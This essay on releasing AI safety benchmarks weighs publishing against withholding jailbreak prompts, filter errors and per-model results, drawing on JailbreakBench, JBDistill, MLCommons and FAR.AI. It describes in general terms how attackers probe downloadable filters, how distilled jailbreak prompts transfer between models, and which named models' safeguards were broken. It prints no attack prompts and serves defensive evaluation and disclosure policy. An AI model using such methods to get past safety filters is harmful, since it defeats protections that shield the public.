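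The proposal covers many kinds of flaw besides jailbreaks, including racial bias and invented facts. Longpre explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people now tend either to email a developer and never learn what happened, or to shame it on social media. Longpre and Appel recognise that early reporting is riskier when several systems share a flaw, which is one reason they want a central body to set the delay.

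Part of this system has existed since July 2026, when researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it is at an early stage and that AI companies can choose not to cooperate. The tool could be particularly useful to benchmark authors, who often find failures in several companies' models at once. Without it, they may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to report to one company, email another, and give up on reporting to a third.

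### Filters that anyone can download

Reporting a flaw works differently when the filter's weights are public. Attackers can test requests on their own copy, privately and without limit, as Cutwail's operators did with SpamAssassin. They can also see the exact score and calculate which parts of a request affect it most, which is more than a hosted filter's verdict usually reveals.

An attacker who has the filter's weights and some technical skill gains very little from published boundary pairs, because they can find the filter's errors themselves, including errors on the exact request they care about. Publishing detailed results would still help people who lack that skill, but it would also help the filter's users, who may have no other independent evidence about its weaknesses. The case for publication is therefore stronger than it is for a hosted filter that attackers can test only slowly.

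When a company uses a public filter inside a private product, attackers may not know which filter it is. Revealing this in a benchmark could help them more than publishing hundreds of the filter's mistakes, because they could then practise on the public copy. How well this would work depends on how much the company has changed, since it may have adjusted the threshold, retrained the filter on its own data or added other safeguards.

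Public filters can also help attackers practise against other systems, as a benchmark's automated judge can. Filters trained on similar data may share some errors. Public malware classifiers and commercial antivirus products agree only to a limited extent, which suggests that such practice would be useful but unreliable.

### What the law lets developers withhold

The European Union and California both require developers of the most advanced models to disclose some information, but neither requires them to publish a detailed account of their filters' errors.

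The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office reports on their models' most serious risks and on their safeguards. They also agree to publish summaries if this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. They may leave out details that the regulator sees if publishing them would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information.

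California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

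A company could reasonably use either rule to withhold prompts that defeat its filter, or the threshold at which it bans an account. Removing an overall miss rate would be harder to justify, because knowing it does little to help attackers decide what to type. But "public safety" and "commercially sensitive" are broad enough that a company might also try to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. California's requirement to explain redactions gives readers some protection, though they can't check the explanation without seeing the original.

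These rules apply to what developers publish about their own models. Independent researchers who release a benchmark have no equivalent list of what they may or should remove.

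## Release practices for safety benchmarks

Benchmark authors have no shared rules about what to release, so their practices vary. Some publish everything, including attacks that worked on named models. Others make users apply for access, replace prompts that no longer make a useful test, or run the test themselves and publish only the results.

### Open, gated and regenerated tests

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released *JailbreakBench* in full. It contains 100 harmful requests, a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic, and an automated judge. It also has a public archive of attacks on named models, with the exact prompts, the models' answers and the number of queries each attack took.

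Chao and colleagues objected that many earlier papers had withheld their prompts, so nobody could reproduce the results. They also expected developers to train models on the archived attacks, and they showed their results to leading AI companies before publishing. Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the material. Defenders clearly found it useful, but we don't know from this whether attackers did.

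*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset for *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, as gated and versioned. Gating keeps out web crawlers and casual downloaders, and it leaves a record of who has the data. Version numbers let researchers replace items without confusing old scores with new ones. But approved users can still pass the data on. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year (these numbers are invented), the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Gating a popular dataset therefore mostly delays leaks.

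*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents JBDistill, software meant to make benchmark prompts easy to replace. The software applies published attacks to 200 harmful requests, tries the results on four small open models, and keeps 500 of the most successful prompts. Once developers have trained on one set, it can produce another.

A replacement set is only useful if it ranks systems in much the same way as the original. Zhang and colleagues built a second set with none of the original prompts and used both sets to rank ten models. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which for ten models is

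τ = 1 − 2d/45

where 45 is the number of pairs of models and d is the number of pairs that the two sets put in opposite order. The result was 0.822, so d was 4, and the two sets agreed about 41 of the 45 pairs.

An attacker could use the same software to get new prompts. Those prompts also transfer well to other models. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models they had not used to build the benchmark, and 10 gave harmful answers more often than the four small models did on average.

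Zhang and colleagues considered it safe to release their code because they had used only attacks whose code was already public. That overlooks their own contribution, since their best selection method raised the success rate on other models to 81.8%, from 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning also applies, since researchers can justify every new release by pointing to earlier ones.

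### AILuminate's practice and official tests

MLCommons keeps part of its AILuminate safety benchmark private. The first full version has a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set stays private. MLCommons also offers two practice tests. Developers can run one themselves with an open-source judge, while the other uses the same private judge as the official test.

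MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool of prompts, so it can detect overfitting by comparing a system's scores on them. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 5% of the whole pool. The difference between its two scores would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 12,000), or about 0.28 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 points. If the system did better on the practice set by much more than that, its developer probably trained it on the practice prompts.

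In one AILuminate report, MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for testing but don't appear in the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out. Because the report names them, readers can at least see that the results are incomplete.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate tests AI systems with plainly worded harmful requests. In October 2026, MLCommons released the first complete version of a companion benchmark that measures how systems respond to such requests with known jailbreaks added.

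Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three had at most 31 billion parameters and five were larger. The researchers chose them mainly by number of downloads, with no more than one from each company in each size class.

The 264 original prompts, or seeds, came from the AILuminate practice set, with 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. The practice prompts were first run on 12 systems. Only prompts that at least two systems answered unsafely were kept, with preference for those that most of the other systems handled safely. Two people then picked the final 24 in each category. Because this process selected requests on which systems disagree, the results don't estimate how often a system fails on ordinary harmful requests.

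Each system received the seeds both as written and after a jailbreak had transformed them. Maple and colleagues used 12 attacks but report results for only 11, because their automated judge couldn't assess the other one properly.

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that MLCommons calls the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

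Those three systems may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason, but they may also have failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, so these results aren't good evidence that the larger systems are robust.

When attacked, systems worsened most on the topics they otherwise handled best. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation.

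### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

| Part | Published | Withheld from the public, kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | An overall grade and resilience gap for each named system; results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all systems | Each system's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Attacks | A taxonomy of jailbreaks | Which attacks the benchmark uses, their code and settings, and which seeds each one transformed |
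| Prompts | How the researchers chose the seeds | The transformed prompts |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules for deciding what is unsafe, and error rates | Its component models, instructions, thresholds and method of combining verdicts |
| Evidence | The number of human-labelled responses and how far the labellers agreed | All prompts and responses, human labels and scoring records |

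MLCommons reached this position in stages. For the October 2025 draft of the benchmark, it tested 39 text systems but didn't name them in the results. In February 2026, it published the taxonomy and method without any scores. It gave developers 14 days' notice before naming their systems in the new version. A developer could have kept its name out of the results only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

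### The reasons for withholding results

Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. They also judge each part of the benchmark by the worst harm it could realistically cause instead of the typical harm. For each hazard, they consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also ask how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or lack materials.

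This reasoning led to different plans for two of the most serious topics. An attack with indiscriminate weapons could be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for would-be attackers. Maple and colleagues therefore expect never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average over all systems.

Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. Maple and colleagues expect to publish such results in future. Although material that sexually exploits children has no lawful purpose, being less secretive about these results than about those for weapons is sensible if those organisations can act on them. For weapons, Maple and colleagues don't identify a comparable group that needs public results showing which system is weakest.

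For now, the benchmark withholds each system's results on individual hazards, even the less serious ones, because it lacks reliable margins of error. An MLCommons member suggested requiring such margins for results this sensitive. With only 24 seeds per hazard, a system that gave no unsafe answers to the plain prompts about weapons could still have a true failure rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

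Errors by the automated judge add to this uncertainty. On a set of responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged 18.65% under attack, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled set. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

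It's less clear that withholding these details hinders attackers much, since they can download all eight systems and practise on them in private. A published weakness could still help less skilled attackers for years, because nobody can fix every downloaded copy. Secrecy is probably more useful here for stopping developers from training their systems to pass the test.

MLCommons discussed disclosure in a June 2026 post, *The patch model is breaking*. Maple and colleagues cite it for the point that attackers can also use findings meant for developers to learn which systems are vulnerable and which kinds of attack work. MLCommons and other experts have also advised on responsible disclosure for ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI. Benchmark authors lack shared rules for disclosure, which a standard could eventually provide.

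### When to replace a prompt

Even a private prompt becomes less useful as AI systems improve. MLCommons is building a system that replaces AILuminate prompts based on how well they work instead of on fixed dates. It identifies prompts that have become worse at distinguishing between AI systems, prompts that nearly every AI system passes, and groups of prompts whose results have become correlated and so measure much the same thing.

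MLCommons bases these measurements on item response theory, which designers of exams such as the SAT use to assess questions. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a system passes a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates stronger systems from weaker ones. The information that one result gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when the system has an even chance of passing. If the system has a 99% chance, the prompt gives only about a twenty-fifth as much information, so replacing it would improve the test.

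AILuminate has reserve prompts for this purpose. After each change, the new system will check that the set still covers all 12 hazard categories with a suitable range of difficulty and language. If a category has too few prompts, the next group of writers will get instructions to add more. The system will also record who wrote each prompt, when and why.

Borderline prompts need different treatment because automated judges often disagree about the responses. MLCommons cites research by Messing that attributes 44–61% of the variation in safety measurements to such disagreement. Benchmarks usually include these prompts with unreliable scores or quietly drop them. Because these prompts often test the most important distinctions, MLCommons plans to send them to qualified human reviewers.

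MLCommons also wants more people to write prompts, including volunteers from member organisations and approved members of the public. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will have seen parts of a private test.

Replacing prompts protects the benchmark better than it protects the systems being tested. MLCommons can drop a prompt from the test the day it leaks, but if the prompt gets past a filter, attackers can use it until the developer changes the filter.

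### Objections to private benchmarks

When tests are private, other researchers can't check the results, which is the problem that led Chao and colleagues to publish their tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *HELM Safety* about outside evaluators testing models before release. They also point out that the UK's AI Safety Institute published results for five models without naming them, so readers couldn't use the results to choose between products.

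Maple and colleagues reply that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check, but a member isn't fully independent. An outside auditor could relabel a random sample of responses and publish only the judge's error rate, without revealing any prompts. With 400 responses, the auditor could measure a 20% error rate to within about four percentage points.

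Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test. The jailbreak benchmark was meant to exclude any model that had helped create its attacks, because the attacks might work unusually well on that model. After running the test, Maple and colleagues found that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems tested. They reported this and calculated that it couldn't have changed the system's grade. But an outsider would have struggled to find the overlap, because the identity of the attacks is secret.

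Readers know to be cautious about the judge's accuracy only because MLCommons published its error rates for both versions of the benchmark. MLCommons said in 2025 that the full version would have a more accurate judge. The share of unsafe responses that the judge missed fell slightly, from 17.1% to 16.4%, but the share of safe responses that it flagged rose from 29.7% to 37.9%. The two versions used different test responses, so the judge may not have become worse.

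Another objection is that the people who decide which researchers to trust tend to favour established groups. They may prefer researchers they already know and refuse others without giving a reason. Conflicts of interest are also possible. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the jailbreak benchmark, and two of the eight systems are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers can't check for themselves.

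Longpre et al. (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, call for robust third-party evaluation, which won't happen if only a few organisations can see the evidence. MLCommons partly addresses this problem by inviting researchers to join its working groups. It could do more by publishing its criteria for access, answering applications within a fixed time, and letting an outside body hear appeals.

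Benchmark operators could also publish retired prompts, as exam boards publish past papers. Outsiders could then rerun part of an old test and look for bad labels. To prove that they hadn't altered the prompts, the operators could publish a cryptographic hash of the full set with the original results. A hash is a short code that anyone can recalculate from the data, and it changes if someone edits even one word. MLCommons has reserved the right to publish AILuminate prompts but hasn't promised to do so.

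Retired benchmark prompts can still be harmful. A jailbreak that no longer works on new systems may still work on older ones that people have downloaded. Old prompts may also reveal the style of those still in use. Benchmark operators could reasonably publish retired plain requests within a year or two, and keep retired jailbreaks and dangerous answers private for much longer.

### A procedure for deciding what to release

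These practices suggest five questions an author can ask about each part of a benchmark. The answers can differ between prompts, labels, an automated judge and test results. The questions are based partly on what some organisations already do and partly on inferences from the evidence on spam, malware and software flaws.

| Question | What the answer implies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the worst realistic harm? | If it is low, publish, but keep some items private for later testing. If it is high, continue. | Established: MLCommons judges releases this way |
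| What do attackers already have? | If they can get equivalent information quickly, cheaply and safely, withholding it achieves little. | Inference, although jailbreak severity scales use a similar comparison |
| Does it show what a named system allowed? | If not, publish it or restrict access. If so, treat it as a report of a flaw. | Partly established: MLCommons withholds detailed results for each system, but the general rule is inference |
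| Does the failure transfer to other systems? | Test several systems and tell every affected developer. | Established for software, inference for AI filters |
| How quickly can developers repair it? | Wait for a fix or a deadline. If no repair is possible, withhold the details. | Notice is established; checking the fix with new prompts and withholding unfixable details are inference |

Severity comes first because low-severity material rarely needs the other checks. Developers are starting to agree on how to measure the severity of jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common scale in November, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

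What attackers already have depends largely on how freely they can test the filter. An author should compare the release with what likely attackers can do, not with what an expert with unlimited time could do.

Results for a named system can range from one overall score to a record of every answer. Overall scores are now common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests and one of its own into a single score for each model. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Such a score can help a customer choose a product but is of little use to an attacker.

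An author has to test more than one system to judge whether a prompt that works on one will work on others. The JBDistill results show that success against a few small models can predict success against many others, so authors shouldn't assume that a prompt is harmless to a company's product just because they never tested it there.

Repairs are harder to judge for filters than for ordinary software. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, deals with this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* by separating security vulnerabilities from most other problems with a model's behaviour. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as clear flaws that attackers could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. These include universal jailbreaks and a small number of other severe safeguard failures. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations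 requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but an author should still check the fix with new harmful and harmless prompts before publishing details.

### Two releases compared

Suppose a university team has written 1,000 boundary pairs, each labelled by people, on a topic where a wrong answer would cause little harm. The data include no AI system's answers. Misuse would do little damage, and an attacker could easily write similar prompts.

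The team should publish most of the pairs, along with its labelling instructions, and it doesn't need to wait for any company. It might keep 300 randomly chosen pairs private. If a filter gets 10% of those wrong, the team would know its error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. A filter that does much better on the public pairs than on the private ones has probably been trained on the public ones. The team could later publish the private pairs and replace them with new ones.

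Suppose a team has tested a named company's hosted filter on a topic where misuse could kill many people, and has recorded which requests the filter narrowly allowed and which it narrowly blocked. These records are almost exactly what an attacker would want, because they show where the deployed filter's boundary lies. Without them, an attacker would have to send many suspicious requests and risk a ban to learn the same thing. The recorded requests might also work on other companies' systems.

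This team should send the records to the company immediately and not publish them. It should also test other systems where it safely can and warn their developers. Auditors should be able to examine the records under controlled conditions. Even after a fix, the team should keep the prompts and answers private, for the reasons that justify withholding them from a jailbreak report.

Evaluators disagree about whether this team should publish even an overall result for the named filter. MLCommons wouldn't publish one for weapons, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's results for four named models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

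Attackers can use FAR.AI's results to decide which models to try first. That saves them some time and money, but they could have compared four models themselves fairly cheaply. Customers and regulators can use the same results to see which companies have weak safeguards, which puts pressure on those companies to improve. If a developer can repair its system centrally, publishing an overall result after notifying the developer seems justified, provided the evaluator reports a margin of error and withholds the prompts and methods. The case for publishing is weaker for a downloadable model because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.
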